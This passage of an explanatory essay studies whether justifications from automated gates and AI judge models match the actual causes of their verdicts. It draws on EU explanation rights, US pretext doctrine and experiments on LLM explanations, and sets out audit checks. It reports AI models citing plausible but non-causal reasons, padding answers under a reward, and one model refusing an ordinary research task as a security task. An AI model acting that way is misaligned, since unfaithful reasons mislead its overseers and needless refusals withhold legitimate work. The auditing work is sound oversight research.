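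Even the description of what a platform restricted can be uninformative. More than 75% of the entries from Facebook and Instagram gave the content type as "other", though the platforms labeled all of these as accounts. Pinterest used "other" for every entry. The database accepts these entries because its fixed format ensures only that platforms fill in the required fields. *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026) summarizes earlier research as showing that platforms generally comply with the formal requirements but omit many optional details that would be informative.

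These conflicts don't show that any platform meant to mislead its users. Trujillo and colleagues attribute some of them to companies using different procedures for the database and the reports. But an honest mistake in the automation field misleads people who rely on the entries as much as a deliberate falsehood would.

### Explaining one automated decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, gives people a separate right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when software makes a significant decision about them (Article 15(1)(h)). The EU's highest court interpreted that phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month mobile contract after an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit standing as insufficient.

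The judgment requires a description of the "procedure and principles actually applied", according to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the press release on the case from the Court of Justice of the European Union. The customer must be able to understand which of her personal data the company used and how. Handing over the algorithm isn't enough, because few people could work out from it why they were refused. The Court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell people how far different data would have changed the result, a form of counterfactual explanation familiar from lending.

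So the explanation must be both accurate and intelligible. In this case, the rating Dun & Bradstreet sent the customer may also have differed from the one its system produced. According to Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access*, the customer may ask about such a discrepancy, and the company would have to explain how it reached the actual result. A coherent explanation of the wrong rating would therefore not satisfy the duty.

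A company can't withhold information from a customer simply by invoking trade secrets. It must give the disputed information to a regulator or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see. This arrangement would also suit a gate that gives its auditor a fuller justification than it gives the agent.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates another right to an explanation. It applies when an organization bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems and the decision significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The current text, as given in the European Commission's *Article 86*, entitles that person to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision.

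That wording requires less than the Court's reading of the GDPR. An employer could tell a rejected applicant their rank and explain that a model ranked the applicants and a manager rejected everyone outside the top 20. This would accurately describe the model's role and arguably the main elements of the decision, without revealing why the model ranked anyone where it did. A false account of the model's role would clearly breach the duty, but Article 86 has no phrase equivalent to "actually applied" that would extend the duty to the model's own procedure.

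It is also unclear when people can use the right in Article 86. The article has applied since August 2, 2026, along with most of the AI Act, and the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed other parts of the Act but not this one. However, the Omnibus delayed until December 2, 2027 the rules that classify the systems Article 86 covers as high-risk. The right depends on that classification, so anyone who invokes it before then can expect a dispute over whether it applies. Many systems already in use by that date will stay outside the Act unless their design changes significantly.

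Article 86 also does not apply where another EU law already provides the right to an explanation. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, argues that this excludes credit scoring, because the EU's consumer credit directive has its own duty to explain automated assessments.

### How courts catch a false reason

US courts usually review a government agency's decision on the reasons the agency gave at the time. The rule comes from *SEC v. Chenery*, a case about managers who bought shares in their own company during its reorganization. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) refused to let them exchange those shares on the same terms as other investors, citing principles that courts had developed for people in positions of trust. In 1943 the Supreme Court found that those principles didn't support the refusal. The SEC's lawyers offered a better argument, based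 on the agency's experience with reorganizations, but the Court wouldn't consider it because the SEC hadn't based its decision on it.

The SEC then reconsidered the case, reached the same result and this time gave its experience as the reason. In 1947 the Court upheld the new order. The managers still lost, but the first ruling had required the agency to adopt the better reason as its own and defend a decision based on it, instead of leaving its lawyers to supply one later.

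*Chenery* prevents an agency from replacing its reason, but it does not address reasons that were false from the start. The Supreme Court faced that problem in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross had decided to add a citizenship question to the 2020 census. His only stated reason was that the Justice Department needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act.

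The Court found enough evidence to make the decision reasonable on its face, but it rejected the stated reason as contrived because it did not match the department's own records. Ross had begun pursuing the question soon after taking office, many months before the Justice Department asked for it. His staff had looked for another agency to make the request, then helped shape the one the Justice Department sent. When the Census Bureau offered to discuss other ways of getting the data, the Justice Department declined to meet.

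In this field's terms, the reason was plausible but not faithful. Emails, testimony and the order of events showed this, which scrutiny of the explanation alone could not have revealed.

Courts still don't normally look beyond an agency's official record without strong signs of bad faith, and Chief Justice Roberts wrote that an agency may have unstated reasons alongside its stated one. Four justices would have accepted the agency's explanation. Justice Thomas objected that the Court had never before struck down an agency's action solely because it doubted the sincerity of an otherwise adequate reason. He worried that opponents of any policy could now search the files for a hidden motive, and they will find something in most decisions that involve several people.

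Employment law has a more routine procedure for exposing false reasons. In *McDonnell Douglas v. Green* (1973), McDonnell Douglas had laid off Percy Green, a Black mechanic, who then joined a protest that blocked roads to the company's plant. When the company later advertised for mechanics, it rejected Green's application, citing the protest.

The Supreme Court divided such cases into three steps. The worker first shows that he was qualified for an open job, that the employer rejected him, and that it kept looking for people with his qualifications. The employer must then give a lawful reason. Finally, the worker can try to prove that this reason is a pretext, or cover, for discrimination. The Court said it would be especially relevant if the company had kept or rehired white workers who had done something comparably serious. Green eventually lost, so an employer's reason can survive this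 test.

Courts look at several kinds of evidence for pretext:

- **Like cases.** The employer treats people differently even though the stated reason applies equally to all of them.
- **Timing.** A dismissal closely follows a complaint of discrimination. Timing can also help the employer. In *Clark County School District v. Breeden* (2001), the employer was already considering a transfer before it learned of the employee's lawsuit, so the lawsuit was a poor explanation for the transfer.
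- **Shifting reasons.** The employer gives one reason to the worker and a different one in court.
- **Internal records.** Emails, notes or personnel files contradict the official account.

Three of these appear together in *Foster v. Chatman* (2016), a case about jury selection, where US law uses a similar test. Prosecutors in Georgia removed every Black candidate from the jury in a murder trial and listed several reasons for each removal. They said they removed one woman because she was divorced and, at 34, too young, but they had accepted divorced white jurors and a white juror who was 21. Their main reason for removing a Black man changed over time. The defense obtained the prosecutors' notes about two decades later. In them, the prosecutors had marked the Black candidates by race and put the woman on a list of "definite NOs", although one prosecutor had told the trial court that she was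 merely questionable.

Disproving a reason doesn't identify the real one. In *St. Mary's Honor Center v. Hicks* (1993), the trial judge didn't believe the employer's reasons for firing a Black supervisor but thought personal dislike might explain the dismissal. The Supreme Court held that a worker doesn't automatically win by showing that the employer's reason was false. In *Reeves v. Sanderson Plumbing* (2000), it clarified that a jury may still infer discrimination from the falsehood. An auditor who disproves a gate's justification similarly has good evidence that the text is wrong, but perhaps only a guess about what produced the verdict.

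### Whether judges' own opinions explain their decisions

Legal realists in the early 20th century argued that judges often decide on grounds such as policy, politics or sympathy and then write an opinion that justifies the outcome in legal terms. Joseph Hutcheson, a federal judge, wrote in a 1929 article that he studied the materials, waited for a hunch, and then worked out the legal reasoning for his opinion.

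In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) reran an experiment that tests this view. In the original, by Spamann and Klöhn, 31 US federal judges each decided a simulated appeal by a military officer convicted of aiding war crimes. Spamann and Klöhn varied whether an earlier decision supported upholding the conviction and whether the officer was remorseful or openly scornful of the tribunal. The legal question was whether a conviction required him to have directed his aid specifically at the crimes, and his attitude had no obvious bearing on it.

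The officer's attitude still seems to have mattered a great deal. When the earlier decision supported the conviction, the judges upheld the conviction every time for the scornful officer but only 40% of the time for the remorseful one. Their written rationales relied on standard legal reasoning and never mentioned sympathy.

Each rationale might look sound on its own, but if the outcomes depend on sympathy, some rationales must be leaving out part of the cause. The experiment can't identify which ones, since each judge saw only one version of the case. It was also small, and Posner and Saran note that remorse could conceivably bear on what the officer had intended.

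The researchers gave the same case to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, 25 times in each version. When the earlier decision supported the conviction, GPT-4o upheld it in all 25 runs for the remorseful officer and in 24 of 25 for the scornful one. Tests on many other models largely confirmed that they disregard sympathy. GPT-4o behaved much more like law students, who had also taken part in an earlier version of the experiment, than like judges.

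A GPT-4o opinion that discussed only the law would therefore have been faithful in omitting sympathy, though the same opinion from a judge might not have been. The model's opinions could still be unfaithful in other ways. Posner and Saran suspect, for example, that it was biased toward upholding convictions, because it upheld them more often than the students did when the earlier decision pointed toward overturning them.

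Posner and Saran also explain why they didn't train the model on published opinions to make it more like a judge. Judges don't write about sympathy or ideology, so such training would be unlikely to teach a model to consider them. But it could teach a model to write opinions that cite only respectable grounds and leave out anything else that might sway its verdict.

The standard reply to the realists is that a published reason becomes part of the rule for later cases, whatever motivated the judge. If a court writes that the law doesn't require specifically directed aid, later defendants can expect other courts to apply that statement, even if the first judge was moved by dislike of the accused. Judges who know this have an incentive to choose reasons they are willing to see applied again.

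The experiment offers this reply only modest support. The judges did not follow the earlier decision to a statistically significant degree, but it was only persuasive, so they were free to depart from it. The reply also depends on someone enforcing the reason later, which nobody does in most gates. A judge model may deny a transfer because the recipient is new, then allow a nearly identical one an hour later without being given its first justification.

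Górski draws on the same distinction between how someone reaches a decision and how they defend it. He argues that consumers often learn nothing from technical explanations, and that a right to explanation should therefore include a legal justification as well as a technical account. The legal justification is useful to someone who wants to know whether a refusal was lawful. But someone who wants to predict what a gate will do next still needs the technical account, because a sound argument for a verdict may have had no part in producing it.

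### Checks that carry over to a gate

The *Chenery* rule is the simplest legal practice to copy. A builder can save each justification with its verdict and prevent later edits to the justification. If the company offers a different reason during an incident review, the auditor should log it as a new, separately dated claim and test it against the rule that was running at the time of the decision. The new reason may be correct, but the original must stay on record.

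Timestamps can rule out some justifications. Suppose a gate denies a payment at 14:02:07 and the stated reason is that the recipient has no payment history, but the log shows that the history lookup didn't return until 14:02:09. The lookup result can't have produced the verdict. This check works only if the gate records when each piece of information arrived and when it issued the verdict.

An auditor can search the log for actions that share the cited fact but received a different verdict. If a gate denies a transfer "because the recipient is new" after allowing 30 of the week's 40 other transfers to new recipients, the stated reason is at best incomplete. The auditor can then look for what distinguished the denied transfer, such as a larger amount or a different source account. The look-alike test for credit models uses the same idea.

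Gates are easier to test than the decisions that come before courts, which can compare only cases that have actually occurred. An auditor can run a cue test by submitting the same action to the gate twice with one detail changed, as Spamann and Klöhn did with the officer's remorse in their experiment on judges. The detail should be one that shouldn't matter, and the auditor checks whether changing it changes the verdict and whether the justification cites it. Repeated runs can show that the detail affects that particular gate, whereas the experiment on judges could compare only groups of people.

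An auditor can look for shifting reasons by comparing the explanations the gate sent to the agent, the user and the security team for the same denial. These can differ in length and wording, but a change in the cited cause is a warning sign, such as "unapproved recipient" in the message to the agent and "amount over limit" in the security log. If both causes are true, each explanation is incomplete.

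The census case suggests looking at how a rule came to exist. Suppose a gate blocks uploads to a file-sharing site with the message "blocked to prevent data leaks", but the change history shows that an engineer added the rule to reduce network costs. The message is right that the rule forbids the upload, but it gives a false purpose. Someone who relied on the message might remove the rule once a better leak detector was in place, or extend it to sites that don't raise network costs.

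Finally, the platform studies show the value of comparing records that different parts of a system keep separately. If a gate's justifications attribute 900 denials to its judge model, but the judge's log shows only 600 calls, at least 300 justifications cite a layer that never reviewed the action. Matching totals would be only partly reassuring, as YouTube's ad figures illustrate, so the auditor also needs to match individual cases by a shared identifier, which the owner of a gate can do but public users of the DSA database can't.

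## Checking a justification against a written rule

When a gate runs on written rules, an auditor can compute every set of facts that forced a denial and compare the justification with that list, without needing timestamps or similar cases. The comparison is most useful when a language model writes the justification from the rules and the request. The model usually gives a true reason, but fixing the problem it names doesn't always reverse the denial.

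### Which facts force a denial

A gate might have two rules. It denies any payment above 10,000 and any payment to a new payee without a second approval. An agent tries to pay 12,000 to a new payee without a second approval, and the gate denies the payment.

The three relevant facts are the amount, the payee and whether there is a second approval. A set of facts from this case is sufficient if the gate would give the same verdict in every possible case that shares them. The amount is sufficient by itself, because the gate denies a 12,000 payment whoever receives or approves it. The payee and the missing approval are sufficient together, because the gate denies a payment to a new payee without a second approval, whatever the amount. Neither is sufficient alone, because the gate allows a payment of 50 to a new payee with a second approval or to a known payee without one.

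All three facts together are also sufficient, but that set is larger than necessary. A minimal sufficient reason is a sufficient set that becomes insufficient if any one fact is removed. This denial has exactly two minimal sufficient reasons, {amount} and {payee, approval}.

The deletion algorithm finds one such reason by starting with all the facts and trying to drop each in turn. If it tries the amount first, the other two facts still force the denial, so it drops the amount. It can't drop either of the others, so it returns {payee, approval}. If it tries the payee first, it drops the payee and then the approval, and returns {amount}. Both answers are correct, so an auditor can't learn from a single run how many reasons there are. For a small set of rules, a program can find them all by evaluating every combination of facts.

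The gate still denies the payment if only one fact changes. Lowering the amount leaves an unapproved payment to a new payee, and switching to a known payee or getting the approval leaves a payment of 12,000. No single fact is therefore necessary for the denial, and an auditor who measured only necessity would wrongly conclude that none of the facts mattered.

### When fixing the cited facts works

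Suppose a gate denies a payment with the justification "The amount exceeds 10,000." This is true and fully states a minimal sufficient reason for the denial. But when the agent lowers the payment to 9,000, the gate denies it again for a different reason.

Suppose the agent can change only the facts that the justification cites. It can then reverse the denial if and only if those facts include at least one member of every minimal sufficient reason for the denial. If some minimal sufficient reason contains none of the cited facts, that reason stays in place and forces the denial whatever else changes. Conversely, if no change to the cited facts could reverse the denial, the remaining facts would be sufficient by themselves, so they would contain a minimal sufficient reason that includes none of the cited facts.

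For the payment, the smallest sets that meet the condition are {amount, payee} and {amount, approval}. Neither is a minimal sufficient reason, because the amount alone forces the denial. So the shortest accurate explanation of this denial can't also be useful advice.

The conflict disappears when the reasons overlap. If the first rule denied only payments above 10,000 *without a second approval*, the two reasons would be {amount, approval} and {payee, approval}. Either reason would then be enough for recourse, because getting the approval satisfies both rules.

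Arunkumar (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, calls this property recourse validity and presents the condition as a version of a known result about formal explanations. Arunkumar also treats whatever the person is asking for as fixed. An agent with an invoice to settle can't usefully pay someone else, so the payee is fixed and only {amount, approval} would work. If the invoice also fixes the amount at 12,000, nothing the agent can change will help.

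Whether an explanation passes can depend on what is held fixed. One of Arunkumar's rule sets blocks privileged containers (packaged programs with wide access to the machine they run on), but only in requests that aren't updates. Changing the request to an update would reverse every such denial, but it wouldn't help a developer who wants to create something new.

### How language models explain rule-based denials

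The US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) bars families from public housing if they have net assets above $100,000 or own a home suitable for them to live in. One family in Arunkumar's test fails both rules. Gemma-4-12B, a small Google model, had both rules in its prompt and cited the right regulation, but explained the denial by the assets alone. If the family reduced its assets and reapplied, it would be denied again because of the home.

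Arunkumar turned seven published rule systems into small programs that can compute every reason for a denial. Two are sets of access rules in the Cedar policy language, two are Gatekeeper rules, which control what may run on a computing cluster, and three cover eligibility for US food assistance, public housing and federal student aid.

The rules alone are enough to calculate how often a single reason fails to give recourse. In six of the seven systems, no single reason would give recourse in at least 95% of the denials that had several reasons. The exception was a Cedar policy modeled on GitHub, in which the reasons share a fact about the requester's role. Most denials under the eligibility rules had several reasons, including 2,176 of the 3,108 for food assistance. These figures weight every combination of facts equally, so they aren't rates for real applicants. The programs also simplify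 the law, and the one for food assistance covers only one-person households.

Arunkumar then drew 60 denials from each system, 30 with several reasons and 30 with one. He used twenty language models to explain them, giving the larger models only the denials with several reasons. The standard prompt contained the request, the verdict, the rules, a sentence on how the rules combine, and an instruction to write two to four sentences for an audit log. With variations on this prompt, the models produced 141,750 explanations.

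Another language model listed the facts that each explanation gave as reasons, and a program checked whether changing them could reverse the denial. Every result therefore depends on how accurately the model extracted those facts. Arunkumar labeled 200 explanations by hand and reached the same conclusion about recourse as the automated extraction on 95% of them. Eight explanations passed only under the automated labels and one passed only under the human labels, so the disagreements mostly favored the models. Because the author was the only annotator, these labels are weaker evidence than labels from several independent annotators would be.

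On the denials with several reasons, the share of explanations that gave recourse ranged from 23% to 99%. The five models from Anthropic and OpenAI scored between 92% and 99%, four open models of medium size between 44% and 97%, and 11 small open models between 23% and 70%. All groups did worse as the number of reasons grew, as the table shows. (It counts reasons after fixing what the person asked for.)

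| Reasons for the denial | Facts to change, on average | Small open models | Small open models, asked for every rule | Open models with reasoning on | Anthropic and OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.9 | 59% | 90% | 97% | 99% |
| 3 | 2.9 | 33% | 71% | 92% | 98% |
| 4 or more | 4.5 | 12% | 43% | 76% | 84% |

The last row is based on only 34 denials. The Anthropic and OpenAI models also ran at low reasoning effort. At high effort on the same denials, Claude Sonnet 5.5 rose from 76% to 93% and GPT-6 Luna rose to 88%, but Claude Haiku 4.5 reached only 78%.

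### Why checking correctness isn't enough

An obvious check is whether each explanation states a reason that the rules actually produced. Arunkumar measured how well this check identifies explanations that give recourse, using a statistic called AUROC. It is the probability that a randomly chosen explanation that gives recourse scores higher than a randomly chosen one that doesn't, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUROC was 0.93 for the small models' explanations of denials with one reason, but 0.49 across all 20 models for denials with several reasons.

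Explanations that contained exactly one full reason gave recourse 49% of the time, and those that contained no full reason gave it 48% of the time. An explanation without a full reason can still give recourse if it names part of each reason. Suppose the payment gate's first rule applied only at night, so that the reasons were {amount, hour} and {payee, approval}. The explanation "The amount is too high and there is no second approval" would contain neither reason in full, but changing those two facts would get the payment through.

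Three judge models had the same weakness. Each read the rules, the case and an explanation, then rated from 1 to 5 whether the explanation's reasons were true. They gave 84% to 89% of explanations a 4 or 5. The ratings separated useful explanations from useless ones only slightly better than chance (AUROC 0.56 to 0.62). The ratings were no better at identifying explanations that stated a reason from the gate's record of the decision.

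The same judges did much better when asked whether the request would be allowed if the person changed exactly the facts named as reasons. GPT-6 Luna reached 0.97 and Gemma-4-31B 0.92, but Qwen3.8-27B only 0.67. A builder can't tell from the ratings alone which kind of judge they have, but they can find out by comparing the judge's answers with the exact computation on a small set of rules. They could then use a judge that passes this check to assess rules too large to enumerate, though Arunkumar didn't test that step.

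Rating the overall quality of an explanation also worked well, with an AUROC of 0.95 for GPT-6 Luna, but the judge gave that rating just after answering the question about the outcome. On a smaller sample, asking about quality in a separate prompt lowered the AUROC from 0.94 to 0.89, so the earlier question accounted for some of the higher score.

### What improves the explanations

Arunkumar tried telling three small models to write exactly what the person would need to change, but this changed their results by only -6 to +2 percentage points. Asking instead for every rule or missing permission that caused the denial raised the share of explanations that gave recourse by 14 to 61 points for all 14 open models that had started below 90%. The Anthropic and OpenAI models had little room to improve and gained at most 5 points.

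Reasoning before answering helped about as much. Four open models that had scored between 40% and 77% rose to between 89% and 99%, though they cited less than one extra fact on average. When two of them were also asked for every rule, they reached 97% and 98%, but they still failed on 10% to 16% of denials with four or more reasons. Arunkumar didn't read the reasoning, so the study doesn't show why it helped.

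When Arunkumar withheld the policy text, Gemma-4-31B, the strongest open model, fell from 97% to 58%, and from 100% to 15% on public housing. The small models stated true reasons less often without the text, but some of them gave recourse up to 29 points more often. Perhaps they listed more suspicious-looking facts and happened to include the right ones. A justification that cites every changeable fact always passes the recourse test if any fix exists, so a high score doesn't show that the model understood the rule.

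The most reliable method was to compute the reasons and put them in the prompt. Three small models that had scored between 23% and 40% then averaged 95%. When the prompt instead gave them the smallest change that would work, they scored between 58% and 90%, even though they only had to repeat it. These results support systems that generate their text from the rule's trace, but the wording still needs checking.

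All of these scores overstate how well the advice works, because an explanation passes the recourse test if *some* change to the cited facts would work, even one the text never suggests. For the prompt that asked what to change, Arunkumar also extracted the specific changes that the three small models proposed and ran the rules on the altered requests. More than 80% of the explanations proposed a usable change, but only 17% to 21% of all explanations proposed one that led to an approval. Among explanations that had passed the recourse test, the figure was about 60%. Nobody checked this second extraction by hand.

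### Choosing among several true reasons

Language models also seem to choose facts in a way that makes recourse less likely. For comparison, Arunkumar randomly drew as many facts as each model had cited, using only facts that belonged to at least one reason. All 11 small models did worse than these random draws, by as much as 26 points. This is probably because a model tends to cite the facts that make up a single reason, while a random draw spreads across several.

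Arunkumar's earlier paper on guardrail decisions, *Content determination is the faithfulness bottleneck* (INLG 2026 proceedings), is also about the choice of facts. In natural language generation, content determination means deciding what a text will include before wording it. The paper introduced GlassGate, an invented gate for agents' tool calls, and scored explanations against the gate's exact minimal sufficient reasons.

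Its main measure, causal recall, gives a perfect score to an explanation that covers any one reason completely, so "The amount exceeds 10,000" would get a perfect score. In the later study, 37% of the explanations with perfect causal recall left the person denied. The measure is useful for checking whether an explanation contains a real reason, but it can't detect whether others are missing.

GlassGate checks eight blocking rules in order and stops at the first match, so if the fourth and eighth rules both fit a call, only the fourth produced the verdict. A faithful justification would cite the fourth, but someone who wants the call to go through needs to know about both. The justification can read "Rule 4 blocked this call, and rule 8 would also have blocked it." In the payment example, if the gate evaluates its rules together, as Cedar does, neither rule is more the cause than the other.

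In 100 blocked calls, five open models disclosed the reason given in the rule that triggered the block in only 36% to 59% of their explanations. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 95%. For most of these models, reversing the order of the rules in the prompt also changed how often the explanations gave recourse, although it never changed a verdict. Haiku's rate rose from 71% to 87%, and Llama-3.1-8B's rose from 32% to 65%.

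When Arunkumar told the models that the order of the rules had no meaning, the five open models still named some rules more than others. They most often named the rule against writing to unknown domains. Citing that rule makes a convincing security explanation, and a reader who saw many of these explanations would probably overestimate how much the rule mattered.

### Finding the reasons by experiment

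Some auditors can send test cases to a gate but can't read its rules. In *Procedure without Judgment*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can find a minimal sufficient reason under that restriction. The model saw one GlassGate request and its verdict. It then had 30 turns to change facts and see the new verdict, or to ask whether a chosen set of facts was sufficient.

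In one case, an agent tries to email credentials to a public website. Its declared intent is also destructive, and the session is unauthenticated and has two earlier violations. Each of these other details appears in a blocking rule, but none of those rules applies. The rule on destructive intent, for example, covers only tools that can change or delete data. The only minimal sufficient reason is the combination of the email tool, the public destination and the credentials. The justification "Blocked because of destructive intent" would be plausible and would cite a true detail, but that detail did not affect the verdict.

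The deletion algorithm always finds a minimal reason here in ten checks, one for each fact. Haiku 4.5 found one in 58% of 120 cases and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite in 16%. Flash-Lite's answers were nearly always sufficient but contained about two more facts than the smallest reason. Adding an instruction to remove unneeded facts raised Haiku's rate to 75% and Flash-Lite's to 43%.

The two other models are harder to judge. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 50%, but 55 of its 120 attempts ended because it replied twice in prose instead of the required format. It was right on 92% of the other 65. Claude Opus 5 refused most cases because it treated them as a security task. It got the other 21 right, but these were easier than average.

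Arunkumar and colleagues also trained a much smaller model, Qwen3-4B, on 2,000 worked examples of the deletion algorithm. The trained model found a minimal reason in 92% of 64 GlassGate cases. It did so in 69% when trained on 148 examples of the algorithm, and in 53% when trained on 148 correct solutions by Opus and Sonnet. Training on the algorithm gave better results than training on the solutions in each of three repetitions with these smaller sets.

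The 92% didn't carry over to other gates. On three public policies the small model hadn't seen, 94% of its answers were still sufficient, but only 48% were minimal. Haiku, with the added instruction, was right on all 47 cases it shared with the small model. The small model had learned a routine that fitted GlassGate's ten facts, and models trained this way made ten checks even on a policy with only three.

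Further training with rewards based on exact answers didn't help much either. Two runs started from the version taught by Opus and Sonnet, which had 53% accuracy. One reached 56%, a difference well within chance, and the other fell to 6%. An earlier reward that put more weight on sufficiency and coverage than on minimality taught the model to pad its answers. Its exact answers fell from 58% to 33% while its reward rose slightly. An auditor who scores justifications only on whether they include enough would encourage the same padding.

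When a program can evaluate a rule on every possible case, the algorithm is the better choice, and a language model can then word the result. But testing whether a set is sufficient in GlassGate requires evaluating all 124,416 possible requests. An auditor who can only send test cases to a larger gate would have to sample, and could never be certain that a set was sufficient.

The experiment also covered allowed calls, which take longer to explain than blocked ones. One matching rule is enough to block a call, so the minimal reasons for a block contain two or three facts. An allowed call must match none of the eight blocking rules, and its minimal reasons contain three to six facts.

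### Whether to name every rule

Asking for a full list of rules has drawbacks. In Arunkumar's study of the seven rule systems, the small models cited an average of 4.6 facts when asked for every rule, up from 3.3, and for ten of the 11 models a larger share of those facts was irrelevant. Naming every rule that blocked a request also makes it easier for an attacker to work out how the gate makes decisions.

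For benefits, Arunkumar argues that the applicant's interest should come first. Someone who learns about only one of three disqualifying facts may spend months fixing it, going without benefits in the meantime, then reapply and be refused again. The explanation should therefore include every reason, or at least the fact that more than one applies. A US credit notice has the same problem if it leaves out a factor that would be enough for a refusal by itself.

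The argument for benefits seems right, because an applicant gains little by probing a public regulation. But even a full list of reasons won't always help. Under the eligibility rules, between 45% and 86% of the denials with several reasons had no remedy when Arunkumar held fixed what an applicant can't change, such as citizenship. Those applicants need to know that no change would help, and the study didn't measure whether the models' justifications would include this.

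Deciding how many rules to disclose is harder when a gate reviews an agent's actions. If each denial names only one rule, an attacker can learn the rest by fixing each problem and trying again, so withholding the other rules only helps if the gate limits or flags repeated attempts. Withholding them also makes honest agents fix one problem at a time and retry. The gate can send the full list only to the auditor and still warn the agent that other rules apply.

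Some evidence suggests that agents need at least that warning. Arunkumar gave six language models explanations of denials that had several unrelated reasons and asked which facts they would change. When the explanation named only one reason, the models chose facts that covered every reason at most 4% of the time. When it named every reason, they did so between 11% and 96% of the time. The study doesn't show how human applicants would respond, but an agent that receives a denial is a language model, like those tested.

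### Scoring a justification

The auditor first needs the exact rules that were running when the gate made the decision, including how they combine. With those in hand, the check has three steps:

1. **Extract the cited facts.** List the facts that the text presents as reasons, and list any changes it recommends separately. In Arunkumar's tests, some advice worked only because it changed a fact that the text hadn't given as a reason. If a language model does the extraction, a person should check a sample.
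2. **Compute the reasons.** Have a program find every minimal sufficient reason for the recorded case. If the gate stops at the first matching rule, note which one fired.
3. **Score truth, completeness and recourse separately.** For truth, check that each cited fact is correct and belongs to at least one reason. For completeness, count how many of the reasons appear in full. For recourse, test whether changing the cited facts can reverse the denial, while holding fixed what the person asked for and anything they can't change.

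The table applies these scores to possible justifications for the 12,000 payment, assuming that the agent must pay this payee but could pay less.

| Justification | True | Reasons stated in full | Recourse |
|---|---|---|---|
| The amount exceeds 10,000. | Yes | 1 of 2 | No |
| The amount exceeds 10,000 and the agent sent the request at 2 a.m. | Partly | 1 of 2 | No |
| The amount exceeds 10,000 and the payee is new. | Yes | 1 of 2 | No |
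| The amount exceeds 10,000 and there is no second approval. | Yes | 1 of 2 | Yes |
| The amount exceeds 10,000. Separately, the payee is new and there is no second approval. | Yes | 2 of 2 | Yes |

A single score would not show what is wrong with each justification. The fourth gives the agent everything it needs to fix this payment, but it doesn't mention that the payee is new, so a reader might conclude that every payment needs a second approval. Arunkumar found that 23% of the explanations that gave recourse were incomplete in this way. Such explanations may be enough for an agent to finish its task, but an engineer looking for a faulty rule needs a complete one.

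If the justification recommends a specific change, the auditor should also run the gate on exactly that change. "Lower the amount to 10,000 and get a second approval" passes, because the rule denies only payments above 10,000. "Lower the amount and get a second approval" doesn't specify a value, so an agent could follow the advice by lowering the payment to 11,000 and still be denied.

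## Testing the reasons a language model gives for its own verdict

When a gate runs on written rules, a program can compute the true reasons for a denial, but an auditor has no list of true reasons to compare with a judge model's justification. The auditor can instead test the judge by changing one fact in the recorded case and comparing the new verdict with the old one. If the judge denied a payment because the recipient was new, it should usually allow the same payment to a recipient the company has paid for years.

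### Scoring each fact

Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *Necessary or Sufficient?*, turn this idea into two scores. Suppose a judge gave the verdict *y* on a case. To measure the necessity of a fact *f*, the auditor changes *f*, leaves everything else alone and runs the judge several times:

$$\text{necessity}(f)=\frac{\text{runs with } f \text{ changed in which the verdict differs from } y}{\text{all valid runs with } f \text{ changed}}$$

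To measure sufficiency, the auditor keeps *f* and removes or masks the other changeable facts:

$$\text{sufficiency}(f)=\frac{\text{runs with only } f \text{ kept in which the verdict is still } y}{\text{all valid runs with only } f \text{ kept}}$$

In an invented case, an agent proposes to pay 4,800 to a new supplier at 11:40 p.m., using bank details that arrived by email. The judge denies the payment with the justification "The recipient is new and the amount is large." The auditor first runs the unchanged case 20 more times. The judge denies the payment 18 times and allows it twice, so the verdict changes in 10% of runs without any edit to the case. The auditor then tests each fact by editing it and running each edited version 20 times.

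| Fact | Changed to | Allowed after the change | Necessity | Denied with only this fact kept | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New recipient | Paid monthly for two years | 5 of 20 | 0.25 | 7 of 20 | 0.35 |
| Amount of 4,800 | 48 | 3 of 20 | 0.15 | 4 of 20 | 0.20 |
| 11:40 p.m. | 10:15 a.m. | 2 of 20 | 0.10 | 3 of 20 | 0.15 |
| Bank details from an email | Details from the supplier register | 17 of 20 | 0.85 | 16 of 20 | 0.80 |

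The baseline for necessity is 0.10 here, about what an edit that did nothing would score. So the hour had no measurable effect, and the amount had little or none. The source of the bank details clearly mattered, though the justification doesn't mention it.

Sufficiency needs a separate baseline, which is how often the judge denies the payment when the auditor masks all four facts. If that happens in 3 of 20 runs, the baseline is 0.15, and again only the bank details score far above it. Without this baseline, every fact would get a perfect sufficiency score if the judge simply denied every incomplete request.

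The recipient's effect is harder to assess, because a gap as wide as 5 against 2 would arise by chance about 40% of the time even if changing the recipient had no effect. The auditor would need about 100 runs of each version to have a good chance of telling a true rate of 25% from one of 10%. So the justification cites one fact that may matter a little and one that probably doesn't, and it omits the fact that mattered most. An agent that relied on the justification might split the payment into smaller ones and be refused again.

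The auditor should also check that the recorded verdict is typical. If the judge had happened to allow this payment, 18 of the 20 reruns would have produced a different verdict with the facts unchanged. Chance would then be a large part of the true explanation, and a justification is unlikely to mention it.

### How often verdicts change by themselves

Builders often fix the model version and set the temperature to zero, which makes a model pick its most likely next word every time. This reduces variation between runs but may not remove it. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran four judge models with these settings, ten times on each input. Most inputs were pairs of chatbot answers to compare. On one benchmark, two runs of Claude Haiku 4.5 disagreed 0.13% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate was between 5% and 10%.

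Those averages combine many stable cases with a few very unstable ones. When Gemini 2.5 Pro changed its verdict on a comparison at least once in ten runs, two runs picked at random disagreed about 40% of the time. Disputed verdicts are probably more likely to be close calls, so an auditor reviewing them should expect more noise than these averages show.

Language models that judge whether to authorize agents' actions are also inconsistent. In *MetaPermit* (Ma, Hariri and colleagues, 2026), a language model only answers a few fixed questions about an action, such as whether its details match the user's request, and written rules turn the answers into a verdict. These verdicts were 31% more consistent than those a language model gave directly.

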